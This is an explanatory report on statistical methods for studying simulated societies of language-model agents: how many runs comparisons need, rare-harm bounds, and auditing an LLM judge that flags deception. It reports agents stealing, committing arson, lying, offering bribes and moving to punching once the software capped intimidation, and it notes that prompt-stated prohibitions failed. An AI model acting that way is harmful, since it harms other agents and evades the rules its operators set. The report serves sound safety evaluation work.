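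The plan should also state how researchers will treat events near the end of a run and runs that stop early. In the third study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the punished agent committed no further crime after eight of the 57 punishments. Seven of those eight came in the last two hours of a 48-hour run, when there was little time left to reoffend, so they are weak evidence that punishment worked. Another run in that study reached its spending limit at hour 43. The researchers first compared each pair of runs only up to the last hour that both had reached. They then repeated three runs with a higher limit, and the result for their hypothesis didn't change. Discarding stopped runs could bias the results, because if agents use more tokens when there is more conflict, the most violent runs will reach the limit first.

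### When a model is the judge

The software records when an agent steals but not when it lies, so Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify all 70,489 logged actions to find deception. They then checked each flag against records of credits, votes and other events. In the mixed world, Gemini flagged 28 actions as deceptive. The researchers confirmed 12, rejected seven and could not settle the other nine from the records, so between 43% and 75% of the flags were correct.

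The judge's errors were spread unevenly across worlds. None of its 29 flags in the Claude world turned out to be false, compared with four of eight in the Grok world. The judge sometimes flagged agents that had truthfully reported a theft or arson. Agents in a town with more crime have more true accusations to make, so this kind of error can make a violent town look dishonest too. Applying the same correction to every world would not fix this.

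The flags were not independent either. The 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes, because a false claim sent to five agents counted as five flags.

The audit started from flagged actions, so it can't show how many lies the judge missed. When a request to the judge failed, the software recorded all 50 actions in the batch as innocent. The judge is also from the same model family as the Gemini agents and may have flagged their actions too rarely. To estimate the number of missed lies, researchers could check a random sample of unflagged actions from every condition, preferably without knowing which condition each came from.

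### Preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by recording their hypotheses, conditions, outcomes, number of runs and analysis before the main runs begin. This makes it harder to stop as soon as the results look good or to present a chance finding as what the study set out to test. Emergence World has eleven indicators. A study that tested eleven independent outcomes at the 5% level would have a 43% chance of at least one "significant" result even if nothing had any effect (1 − 0.95¹¹).

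The study by Zheng and colleagues shows why the choice of main outcome matters. They measured personality with a questionnaire, along with conformity and consistency of wording. Only the questionnaire met their criteria in both scenarios, while the other two measures did so in one. They made the questionnaire their main outcome and state that they did not preregister this choice, so readers can't verify that they made it before seeing the results.

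Hyland-Wood and colleagues preregistered their study, and one of their predictions was wrong. They expected the most crime in towns with no enforcement, but those towns had 191 crimes in total, compared with 267 and 260 in two conditions that punished proven crimes.

But preregistration did not make their tests strong. In one of the two conditions with punishment, agents could prove a crime through witnesses, whose reports succeeded only some of the time. In the other, they could use a signed record of every action. The researchers predicted fewer crimes with the signed record in at least three of five pairs of runs. There were fewer in exactly three, and the total number of crimes was almost equal in the two conditions. If the record made no difference, this prediction would come true half the time. In the third study, there were fewer crimes with the record in four of five pairs, and a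 result at least that good would happen by chance about 19% of the time.

Preregistration also could not separate the effects of two things that the design changed together. Agents in the signed-record condition read that a reported crime "is always proven", while the others read only that it might be proven. The record, the wording or both could have reduced crime. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that adding a condition with the signed record but the weaker wording would help separate the two effects.

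## How many runs a comparison between conditions needs

A preregistered plan has to state the number of runs, and many researchers choose three or five out of habit. The same habit caused trouble in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained one program ten times, changing only the seed, and then compared two groups of five runs as if they came from different programs. The p-value was 0.0016, which means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would have a probability of 0.0016 if the conditions didn't really differ. By custom, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant, so the difference counted as significant even though both groups used the same program.

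Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give a similar example. They compared two sets of five runs, obtained a p-value of 0.031, and then revealed that both sets came from the same program. They also describe a procedure for choosing the number of runs in advance, which works just as well for agent societies:

1. Run a pilot of each condition, using the final version of the simulation.
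2. Calculate the standard deviation between runs in each condition.
3. Decide on the smallest difference worth detecting.
4. Calculate how many runs give the desired power, usually 80%.

The third step is to judge how small an effect still matters, which a pilot can't determine. If the operator of a town wouldn't pay for a new safeguard unless it halved crime, the study should be able to detect a halving. *How Many Times Should One Run a Computational Simulation?* (Seri and Secchi, 2017) points out that researchers can also make an effect easier to detect by testing an extreme version first. Detecting the effect of a 50-credit fine should take fewer runs than detecting that of a one-credit fine, although the result then applies only to large fines.

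### The formula

Suppose each condition gets n runs and the standard deviations are s₁ and s₂. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

SE = √[(s₁² + s₂²) / n]

At the 5% level, a test calls a difference significant if it lies more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is Δ, the observed difference will vary from study to study in a bell curve centred on Δ. About 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. A study therefore has 80% power if Δ is 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

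n = 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²) / Δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. If both conditions have the same standard deviation s, this is roughly 16 × s²/Δ². Detecting a difference of one standard deviation therefore takes about 16 runs per condition, or 17 after a small correction for having to estimate the standard deviations.

Because Δ is squared, detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that their coding test needs about nine runs per agent to detect an improvement of two points and 36 to detect an improvement of one point. Eight runs would be enough to detect a one-point improvement for the least variable agent they measured.

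### Ten runs of CoordX World

Hyland-Wood and colleagues published the crime count for each run in the two punishment conditions of their second study, where proof came from either witnesses or a signed record.

| Condition | Crimes in each run | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | 21, 68, 46, 67, 65 | 53.4 | 65 | 20 |
| Signed record | 123, 89, 13, 33, 2 | 52.0 | 33 | 52 |

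The means are almost equal, but these ten runs don't show that the record made no difference. The 95% interval for its effect extends from about 65 fewer crimes per run to 62 more, so the results are compatible with the record preventing nearly all crime or more than doubling it.

Suppose a new study should detect a halving, from 53.4 crimes to 26.7. The squared standard deviations are 409 and 2,698, so the formula gives

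n = 7.85 × (409 + 2,698) / 26.7² ≈ 34.2

or 35 runs per condition after rounding up. With five, the chance of detecting a halving is only about one in seven.

Seventy runs would not be very expensive. In their third study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues limited spending to $10 per run and later raised the limit to $14 for some runs. At those limits, 70 runs would cost at most $700 to $980. However, those runs lasted two game days, while the runs in the table lasted three. One run reached its $10 limit after 43 game hours. At that rate, a three-day run would cost about $17, and 70 would cost about $1,170.

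### A pilot of five runs is too small

The figure of 35 depends on two standard deviations that each come from only five runs. If crime counts were normally distributed, the 95% interval for the second condition's true standard deviation would be 31 to 149. Replacing 52 with these two values in the formula gives 16 and 250 runs per condition.

The third study illustrates how unstable such estimates can be. It again used a signed record, but let agents report crimes from anywhere and ran for two days instead of three. Its five runs had 5, 27, 14, 29 and 43 crimes. The standard deviation was 15, or 62% of the mean, compared with 100% in the second study. The change in rules may explain part of this, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance with five runs in each study.

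The next table shows how the uncertainty in a pilot's estimates falls as the pilot grows. It assumes that results follow a bell curve and vary equally in the two conditions. The ranges are 95% intervals, given as multiples of the pilot's estimates.

| Runs in the pilot | True standard deviation | Number of runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
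| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 0.58 to 2.1 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 0.63 to 1.8 |

Small pilots also tend to underestimate the standard deviation, by about 6% on average with five runs. Colas and colleagues give an example in which the estimate is 40% too low, which is unlikely but plausible. A researcher who wants to detect a difference of 0.9 times the true standard deviation with a one-sided test would then plan seven runs per condition instead of 17, and would have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting it.

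One recommendation is to use at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main study than the formula prescribes. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests a pilot of about ten runs. For a simulated town that costs $17 per run, a pilot of 20 runs per condition would cost more than half as much as the main study. Ten seems a reasonable compromise if the researchers then plan for a standard deviation somewhat larger than the one they measured.

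### The lowest p-value a few runs can give

Some tests can't produce a significant result with very few runs, however large the effect is. One is the Mann-Whitney test (also called the rank-sum test), which ranks all runs from lowest to highest and checks whether one condition has mostly high ranks. With three runs per condition, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the conditions. In two of them, the most extreme, every run of one condition scores above every run of the other, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

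In simulations reported in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019), the test accordingly never detected an effect with three runs per condition, even when the difference was two standard deviations. The lowest possible p-value is 0.029 with four runs per condition, 0.0079 with five and 0.0022 with six.

Three runs are also too few to tell which condition did better. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares combinations of coding agents and models, with three runs of each. When the researchers redrew the three runs from all those available, the weaker of two combinations on the same model had the higher average in 28% to 44% of draws. They estimate that detecting the largest gap between two agents on one model would take about 66 runs of each agent.

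Counting wins across pairs of runs doesn't solve the problem. The prediction was that the run with the signed record would have fewer crimes in at least three of five pairs. This had a 50% chance of coming true even if the record had no effect. If the record lowered the crime count in 70% of pairs, that chance would be 84%. A success is therefore less than twice as likely with an effect of that size as with none, and it should change a reader's mind only slightly. Five pairs also can't produce a significant result in a two-sided test, because even five wins give a p-value of 0.0625. A one-sided test would need nearly 40 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 70% win rate.

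### Fifteen comparisons with five runs each

The more outcomes a study tests, the lower the p-values it needs. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 15 comparisons, each p-value has to be below 0.05/15, or 0.0033. The Mann-Whitney test can't produce a p-value that low with five runs per condition.

This happened in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026), a simulation of 80 agents in a network. A language model proposed ways to persuade the agents to cooperate, while the agents' decisions followed a formula. In one condition, the software picked the most effective proposal, however manipulative. In another, it first removed proposals that broke fixed rules, such as those that appealed to fear. The full governance system also weighed the remaining proposals against their risks and weakened their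 effect on the agents.

The researchers ran each condition five times and compared all three pairs of conditions on five outcomes, 15 comparisons in all. On four outcomes, including autonomy and fairness, every run with full governance scored better than every run without constraints. Each of these four comparisons had a p-value of 0.0079, the lowest possible with five runs per condition, but none remained significant after correction for the 15 comparisons.

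De Curtò and de Zarzà argued that the effects were nevertheless overwhelming, with standardised differences from 4.9 to 10.7. Differences this large are indeed unlikely to be due to chance. Even a difference of 4.9 standard deviations would give a p-value of at most about 0.0015 in a t-test, which would survive the correction. The t-test compares averages and, unlike the rank test, has no minimum p-value set by the number of runs. A sixth run per condition would also have been enough for the rank test. More runs would not, however, fix a problem with how the simulation calculates autonomy. It subtracts a multiple of the agents' exposure to persuasion, which the governance system reduces by design, so a large difference in autonomy was partly built in.

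The difference between full governance and fixed rules alone is much less certain. The combined score was 0.737 with full governance and 0.726 with fixed rules, a difference of one standard deviation with an uncorrected p-value of 0.22. In their abstract, de Curtò and de Zarzà treat a similar gap from a single run of each condition as confirmation that fixed rules are insufficient. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 17 runs per condition, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

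Researchers can avoid most of the extra runs by naming one main outcome in advance and presenting the others as exploratory. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes overlap. In the governance study, the combined score is the product of the other four outcomes, so the five tests are far from independent. Emergence World's eleven indicators probably overlap too, since a town whose agents die also stops voting and trading.

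### Skewed counts

Crime counts are often skewed, with moderate counts in most runs and very high counts in a few. Two of the five runs in the signed-record condition accounted for 82% of its crimes. The mean crime count was nearly the same in the signed-record and witness conditions, but the median was 33 with the signed record and 65 with witnesses. A researcher who chose between the mean and the median after seeing the data could report either that the record made no difference or that it halved crime.

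The right summary statistic depends on the claim. The mean reflects total harm across many towns, while the median describes a typical town. For safety, the mean is often more relevant because rare violent runs may account for most of the harm, but those runs also make the mean harder to estimate.

Researchers often take logarithms of skewed counts so that a halving has the same size whether crime falls from 100 to 50 or from 10 to 5. If some runs have no crimes, they usually add one to every count first, because zero has no logarithm. On this scale, the typical count is 49 with witnesses and 25 with the record. The 95% interval is still very wide, from one-fifteenth as many crimes with the record as with witnesses to almost four times as many. Detecting a halving would also take more runs, about 50 per condition instead of 35, because the run with only two crimes becomes extreme when logarithms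 are used.

The number of runs needed also depends on the statistical test. Colas and colleagues simulated thousands of comparisons to measure how often each test detects real differences and how often it reports false ones. When both conditions were skewed in the same way and differed by half a standard deviation, the Mann-Whitney test detected the difference 80% of the time with 30 runs per condition. Welch's t-test, which allows unequal spreads, detected it 54% of the time.

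But the rank test became unreliable when the conditions had different shapes. If one condition was skewed and the other symmetrical, the test produced too many false positives, and adding runs made this worse. With two-peaked outcomes and unequal spreads, its false positive rate was above 10% at every sample size, instead of the nominal 5%. Welch's test was more reliable, but its error rate also approached 10% when a condition was skewed. The researchers recommend using Welch's test at a stricter significance level, such as 1%, when the shape of the data is uncertain. That advice suits the crime counts above, where one condition varied more than twice as much as the other.

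### Shuffling and resampling

A permutation test compares the observed difference between two conditions with the differences that result from reassigning the condition labels among the runs. The ten runs in the crime table can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. Every split gives totals at least as far apart as the actual 267 and 260, so the p-value is 1, the highest possible. The test provides no evidence that the means differ, but it doesn't show that they are equal. It also doesn't measure the large difference in spread, because it compares only the totals.

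Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per condition because they found too many false positives. Their implementation seems to be part of the problem, since it sometimes reported significant differences with two runs per condition, where a full two-sided permutation test can't produce a p-value below 0.33. With so few runs, researchers can check every split instead of a random sample, and the test then has the same minimum p-values as the rank test.

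The bootstrap is riskier. It treats the observed runs as if they were the whole population, draws new samples from them with replacement, and uses the spread of the resulting averages as a confidence interval. It doesn't assume the data follow a bell curve, which is useful for unusual outcomes. With only five runs, though, no resampled average can be higher than the highest run. If the true distribution includes an occasional run with 200 crimes and none of the five was one, the interval can't reflect that possibility. Even with bell-shaped data, a 95% bootstrap interval from five runs is usually less than two-thirds as wide as the standard t-interval.

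In 2018, Colas and colleagues found that a bootstrap test with five runs per condition gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of 5%, and advised against using it with fewer than 20 runs. A year later, after testing more kinds of data, they raised the minimum to 50. De Curtò and de Zarzà's bootstrap intervals, which come from five runs, are therefore probably too narrow. This hardly matters for their largest differences, but it matters for the comparison between full governance and fixed rules.

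### Towns that collapse or survive

Collapse is a yes-or-no outcome, so its variance follows from its rate and no pilot estimate of the standard deviation is necessary. Let p₁ and p₂ be the collapse rates in the two conditions and p̄ their average. The number of runs per condition for 80% power is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first square root describes the variation if towns in both conditions collapse at the same rate, and the second describes it if the rates differ as expected. If 50% of towns collapse without a safeguard and 20% collapse with it, the formula gives about 39 runs per condition. Fisher's exact test, which researchers often use for small counts, is more conservative and requires about 45.

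With five runs per condition, Fisher's test is significant only for lopsided results, such as four collapses against none or five against one. If the true collapse rates are 50% and 20%, a comparison reaches significance about 7% of the time. With three runs per condition, even three collapses against none gives a p-value of 0.10. In the first study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, two of three baseline towns collapsed, compared with one of three when the software blocked every crime. Collapse counts alone therefore could not show whether blocking crime helped.

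Comparing conditions takes many more runs when collapse rates are low. Detecting a reduction from 20% to 10% takes about 199 runs per condition, and detecting one from 10% to 5% takes about 435. When outcomes do not split into two groups, comparing the number of survivors usually takes fewer runs than comparing collapse rates, because classifying each run only as collapsed or not discards the difference between a town with four survivors and one with none.

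### Small studies exaggerate what they find

Low power hides real effects, and it also means that a small study that does find a significant difference usually overestimates the size of the effect. In the invented town from the start, the standard deviation was 10 thefts. If a fine really prevents 10 thefts per run and a study uses five runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is 6.3, and a t-test requires a difference of about 2.3 standard errors. If the runs show the usual spread, the result is significant only when the fine appears to prevent at least 15 thefts. Most studies that found the true value of 10 would therefore report no significant effect, and the significant results would come mostly from studies that overestimated it.

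The exaggeration is greater when runs vary more. With five runs per condition and as much variation as in the CoordX World crime counts, a difference has to reach about 63 crimes to be significant, which is more than twice the difference that a true halving of crime would produce.

Such estimates can mislead the next team. If researchers read that the fine prevents 15 thefts and plan to detect that difference, the formula gives seven runs per condition. Their chance of detecting the real effect is then about 40%, and a failure to detect it may look like evidence that the first study was wrong. Seri and Secchi mention the more cautious option of planning for the lower end of the published effect's confidence interval. But if the published effect was only just significant, the lower end is close to zero and the required number of runs becomes very large. In that case it is better to return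 to the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

### How strict the standard should be

Power of 80% and a significance level of 5% are conventions. Researchers who build conventional agent-based models can set stricter targets because their runs often take very little compute. Seri and Secchi calculate the number of runs needed for 95% power at the 1% level. Their effect size is the spread of the conditions' averages divided by the standard deviation of runs within a condition. For three conditions and an effect size of 0.25, they get about 110 runs per condition.

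The following table applies different standards to the halving of crime in CoordX World.

| Significance level | Power | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | about 35 |
| 5% | 90% | about 46 |
| 5%, corrected for 11 outcomes | 80% | about 59 |
| 1% | 95% | about 78 |

Bruce Edmonds, the editor of the book containing Seri and Secchi's chapter, objected that a special standard for simulations looks arbitrary, because experimenters don't change their thresholds when an experiment is especially well controlled. Seri and Secchi report this objection and reply that medical trials sometimes raise power to 90%, and that the founders of this kind of testing wanted researchers to choose thresholds to suit the problem. Their case is weaker for language-model societies, since 78 runs per condition would cost about $2,600 in this example. But safety researchers have their own reason to want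 high power. If a new rule makes towns more violent, a test with 80% power will miss the increase one time in five, and people may then adopt the rule.

Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, reject significance tests for simulations altogether. They argue that almost any difference becomes significant given enough runs, so a low p-value may only reflect a large number of runs. They propose starting with at least 30 runs and adding one at a time. After each run, the researcher divides the variance by the mean and stops once this ratio has barely changed for a fixed number of runs.

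They are right that a significant difference can be too small to matter, so studies should report its size and confidence interval. But their stopping rule has problems. The ratio depends on the units, so measuring wealth in cents instead of dollars makes it 100 times as large, and no single threshold can suit every study. The ratio also tends to settle as runs accumulate, because each new run has less influence on the total. Once the variance is stable, the researcher knows how much the towns differ, but may still have too few runs to compare two conditions. When each run costs $17, doing too many runs is also a much smaller danger than stopping at five.

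### Starting from the budget

Researchers who can't afford the number they need can turn the calculation around and ask what their budget would reveal. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) recommends this as the more practical approach. It calculates the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that a given number of runs can reliably find. From the same derivation as before,

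Δ = 2.80 × √[(s₁² + s₂²) / n]

Given the standard deviations of the crime counts, a study with ten runs per condition can detect a difference of about 49 crimes, and one with 20 runs can detect about 35. The average town had about 53 crimes, so ten runs per condition would be enough to detect only drastic changes. A rule that abolished crime would be easier to detect than this suggests, because the crime counts under it would all be zero and so would not vary. Pairing runs by seed or checking the results at planned points can sometimes reduce the number of runs needed.

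If a study can detect only large effects, the researchers should say so and report the results as descriptive. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used no significance tests for this reason, and warned that another set of runs could change their closest results. Hansen and colleagues name low statistical power as a limitation of their five runs per setting, and present their findings as evidence of possible dynamics. Readers can also calculate the minimum detectable effect themselves for any study that publishes its individual runs. When a paper reports "no significant difference" from five towns per condition, this calculation shows how large a difference the study could easily have missed.

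## Claims that a harmful outcome is rare or absent

Many safety claims about simulated societies are about harms that did not happen, such as collapse, collusion or violence. For example, Fortune (2026) described the society run by Claude in Emergence World as largely stable and democratic, with "zero crime". A clean record is some evidence that a harm is uncommon, but with only a few runs, the true rate could still be very high.

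### What zero events in n runs show

Suppose a town has the same probability p of collapsing in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all avoid collapse is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, five runs will all survive 59% of the time, so five clean runs are quite compatible with that rate. If p is 60%, all five will survive only 1% of the time, which makes that rate hard to believe. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

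(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the bound for medicine in 1983.

| Runs without the event | 95% upper bound on its rate | Rule of three |
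|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | useless (300%) |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

(These bounds are one-sided, since only the upper limit matters here. A two-sided 95% interval would extend to 52% after five clean runs.)

The only public run of the all-Claude world had no crime, but that result is compatible with crime in up to 95% of such worlds. Akkil and colleagues don't say whether their unpublished runs of the all-Claude world were also crime-free. Three crime-free runs would lower the upper bound to 63%.

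Counting agent-days instead of runs would be pseudoreplication, and it would make the bound look much tighter. Ten agents living for 15 days make 150 agent-days, so the rule of three would put the crime rate below 2% per agent-day, even though all 150 come from one run.

A reported zero can also leave out harmful events. The crime count in Emergence World excludes intimidation and all failed attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% doesn't establish a count of zero unless the report also gives the number of trials or explains its rounding. For example, two events in 500 trials round to 0%.

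The same arithmetic applies when every run ends the same way. Five such runs imply, with 95% confidence, that the ending has a probability above 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%. In the second study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, all five towns in which the software blocked crime were still stable at the end. That is encouraging, but such towns could end up unstable up to about 45% of the time.

### The chance of seeing a rare event at all

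Before a study begins, researchers can use the same formula to calculate the chance of observing a problem. If an event occurs in a fraction p of runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of runs with the event | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs | In 30 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 79% | 59 |
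| 1% | 5% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 2,995 |

A study with five runs will therefore usually miss a collapse that happens in one town in 20. At $17 for a three-day run of CoordX World, 59 runs would cost about $1,000 and 299 about $5,100. Looking for an event that occurs in one run in 1,000 would cost about $51,000.

### From runs to deployments

Even a low collapse rate leads to many collapses if people deploy many populations. The expected number is N × p, where N is the number of populations and p is the probability that each one collapses. If a company sees 30 clean runs and then deploys 1,000 similar populations, the runs are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 9.5%, or 95 expected collapses. After 299 clean runs, the evidence would still be compatible with ten expected collapses.

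Ruling out even one collapse is much harder. To keep the chance of any collapse among 1,000 populations below 5%, the collapse rate has to be below about 0.005%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58,000 runs without a collapse, or roughly 58 for every population deployed.

These figures assume that deployed populations resemble the runs in their models, prompts, tools, neighbours and length of operation. If 5% of towns collapse within three days and the daily risk stays constant, for example, a town has a 99.8% chance of collapsing within a year. The risk might instead fall once a town has working institutions, or rise as grudges accumulate. Three-day runs are too short to distinguish these possibilities.

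Deployed populations may also fail together. If 1,000 towns all use one provider's model, an update that triggers the failure could make them all collapse on the same day. Failing together doesn't change the average number of collapses, but it makes many collapses at once more likely.

### Counting near misses

Several methods can reduce the number of runs needed, but each adds an assumption. The simplest is to measure a precursor, something that tends to come before the harm and happens more often. Hyland-Wood and colleagues counted 124 attempted crimes across eight runs in which the software blocked every crime. Three of those runs had 75, 9 and 3 attempts. These counts show how much the absence of crime in all eight runs depended on the block.

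Precursors can also reveal attempted collusion. When Akkil and colleagues checked for bribery and vote-buying, they found about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes in the Grok world alone. Across all five worlds, they could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes. A study that counted only completed bribes would have missed the offers.

To estimate risk from a precursor, researchers need to know how often it leads to the harm, and they can learn this only from runs where the harm occurred. An obvious precursor may also fail to predict the harm. In Emergence World, the GPT-5-mini agents died out after committing very little crime, so crime would have been a poor warning of extinction, and low energy reserves would probably have been a better one.

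Akkil and colleagues suggest that early warning is feasible because the worlds had diverged within the first week. That may be right, but one published run per world is too little evidence to test it. A fair test would be to choose the warning sign in advance and check whether it predicts the outcomes of new runs.

### Extrapolating from the tail

Researchers can also use the worst cases they have seen to estimate how much worse unseen cases might be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) did this for single answers from Anthropic's models. It gave each test query an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that doesn't produce the behaviour in one test may still produce it once in a thousand attempts, so these probabilities are informative even when no test produces it.

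The method takes the ten highest probabilities in the test set and converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). It then fits a straight line to these scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that are at least as risky. If the scores stay on this line, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability p of 0.1% and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. The values of −ln p are 6.9 and 4.6, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by two thirds. The method would predict about 5% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

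When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000 queries, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to tell 2% from 5%. The forecasts depend on just ten queries and assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

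To apply this to societies, a researcher could treat each starting set-up as a query and estimate its collapse rate. With 100 set-ups and 100 runs of each, this would take 10,000 runs. A version that needs less compute would record one continuous measure per run, such as the town's lowest energy reserve, and extrapolate to the level at which most agents die. Both versions assume that the worst cases are more extreme forms of the bad ones. If a town collapsed because its agents voted to remove each other, its energy reserves might not have been low beforehand.

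Later work has tried to estimate small probabilities directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then weighting them to correct for the change. If the unsafe version produces a certain harmful answer ten times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a tenth of one.

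This correction is much harder for a whole town, because it multiplies across every turn. If the two models' probabilities typically differ by 10% at each of 480 turns, a run's weight will typically be too high or too low by a factor of about nine, and a few runs will dominate the estimate. The correction also requires the models' token probabilities, which companies that sell access to models may not provide.

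### Splitting runs at intermediate levels

Splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. Suppose a ten-agent town collapses when fewer than five agents remain. On the way there, it first falls to eight agents and then to six. The probability of collapse is the product

P(falls to 8) × P(falls to 6, given 8) × P(collapses, given 6)

If these probabilities are 20%, 20% and 25%, the town collapses in 1% of runs. A researcher who starts 100 runs will see about 20 fall to eight agents. The researcher saves each of those towns at that moment and continues it five times with new random draws, which makes 100 runs again. About 20 of these fall to six agents. The researcher copies those five times each in the same way, and about 25 of the resulting 100 runs collapse. The 300 partial runs produce about 25 collapses, whereas 300 ordinary runs would produce about three. The 25 collapses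 are not independent, though, because many share the same early history.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to text. The researchers pause a batch of half-written answers at checkpoints, group them by apparent progress towards a harmful ending, and copy the answers in groups that have few. Each answer has a weight, and copies share their group's weight, so the estimate is correct on average whatever measure of progress the researchers choose.

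The choice of measure does affect efficiency. In one test, the small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. When the measure used the model's internal state early on and a toxicity score later, the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. With the toxicity score alone, it was 0.38 times as efficient, because the opening of a story often gives little sign of how it will end. Even the best version's estimates had a standard deviation larger than their mean.

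For a town, the number of survivors is a natural measure of progress, but it won't help if all the agents run out of energy in the same hour. The researcher also has to save the simulation's complete state, including every agent's memories.

Building the intermediate states by hand is easier but riskier. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests that start an agent from prepared states along the way to a dangerous goal. They show that multiplying the success rates of the steps can badly underestimate the risk if a hidden factor affects every step of an attempt. Suppose a factor makes every step succeed in one attempt in ten, and every step fails in the other nine. Two steps tested separately would each succeed 10% of the time, so multiplying gives a 1% chance of completing both, but the true chance is 10%.

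In a town, such a factor could be a feud that began with an agent's early message and that everyone remembers. The feud would persist in a saved town but would be missing from one prepared with eight agents and blank memories.

The same paper also shows that when no harmful outcome has been observed, the strength of the claim this supports depends heavily on whether a failed attempt erases the agent's progress. Ten failures at each of four steps were enough to bound the completion risk at 1%, with 97.5% confidence, for up to 169 attempts if each failure sent the agent back to the start. If the agent kept its progress, the same bound held for only ten attempts. Agent societies keep much of their progress, since deaths and thefts persist.

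### Adding prior evidence

A Bayesian estimate combines the runs with what the researcher believed beforehand. To compare a high collapse rate p₁ with a lower one p₀, multiply the prior odds of the high rate by the likelihood ratio of the clean record:

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Thirty clean runs, meaning runs without the harmful outcome, are 0.20 times as likely if the harm rate is 10% as they are if it is 5%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give the 10% rate a probability of 16%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.86, and the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 46%. As Kaur points out, clean records become less informative as the harm becomes rarer.

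Even if exactly one of the 30 towns had collapsed, the evidence would favour the 5% rate over the 10% rate by more than two to one, because we would expect three collapses at a 10% rate.

The estimate can also include earlier runs. If a researcher starts by treating every collapse rate as equally likely, 30 runs without a collapse give a 95% upper limit of 9.2%. Adding 100 collapse-free runs from an older version of the model lowers the limit to 2.3% if they count fully, or to 3.6% if each counts as half a run. The data don't determine how much weight the older runs should get, so a paper should report the limit for several weights, including zero.

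### Impossible or merely unobserved

One of the baseline towns in the first study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues had no crimes, but another had 33, so the zero doesn't show that baseline towns are free of crime. In the three towns where the software rejected all four crime tools, whatever the model produced, crime was impossible. The rule of three doesn't suit those towns, because the evidence that they will have no such crimes is the code rather than the number of runs. More runs mainly help to find bugs in the code.

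A rule in a prompt doesn't ensure that a harmful outcome will be rare or absent. Emergence World stated its prohibitions in the constitution, the prompt and the tool descriptions, but agents in several worlds still committed theft and arson.

Even when software enforces a rule, the guarantee covers only what the rule describes. In one CoordX World run, the software allowed a limited number of each crime, and agents that had used up their intimidations moved on to punching. Agents could also use permitted messages to mislead each other or plot against a third agent, and the researchers did not measure this. Collapse was still possible when crime was blocked, because agents could run out of energy. A condition can therefore make theft impossible but provide only a few runs of evidence about collapse.

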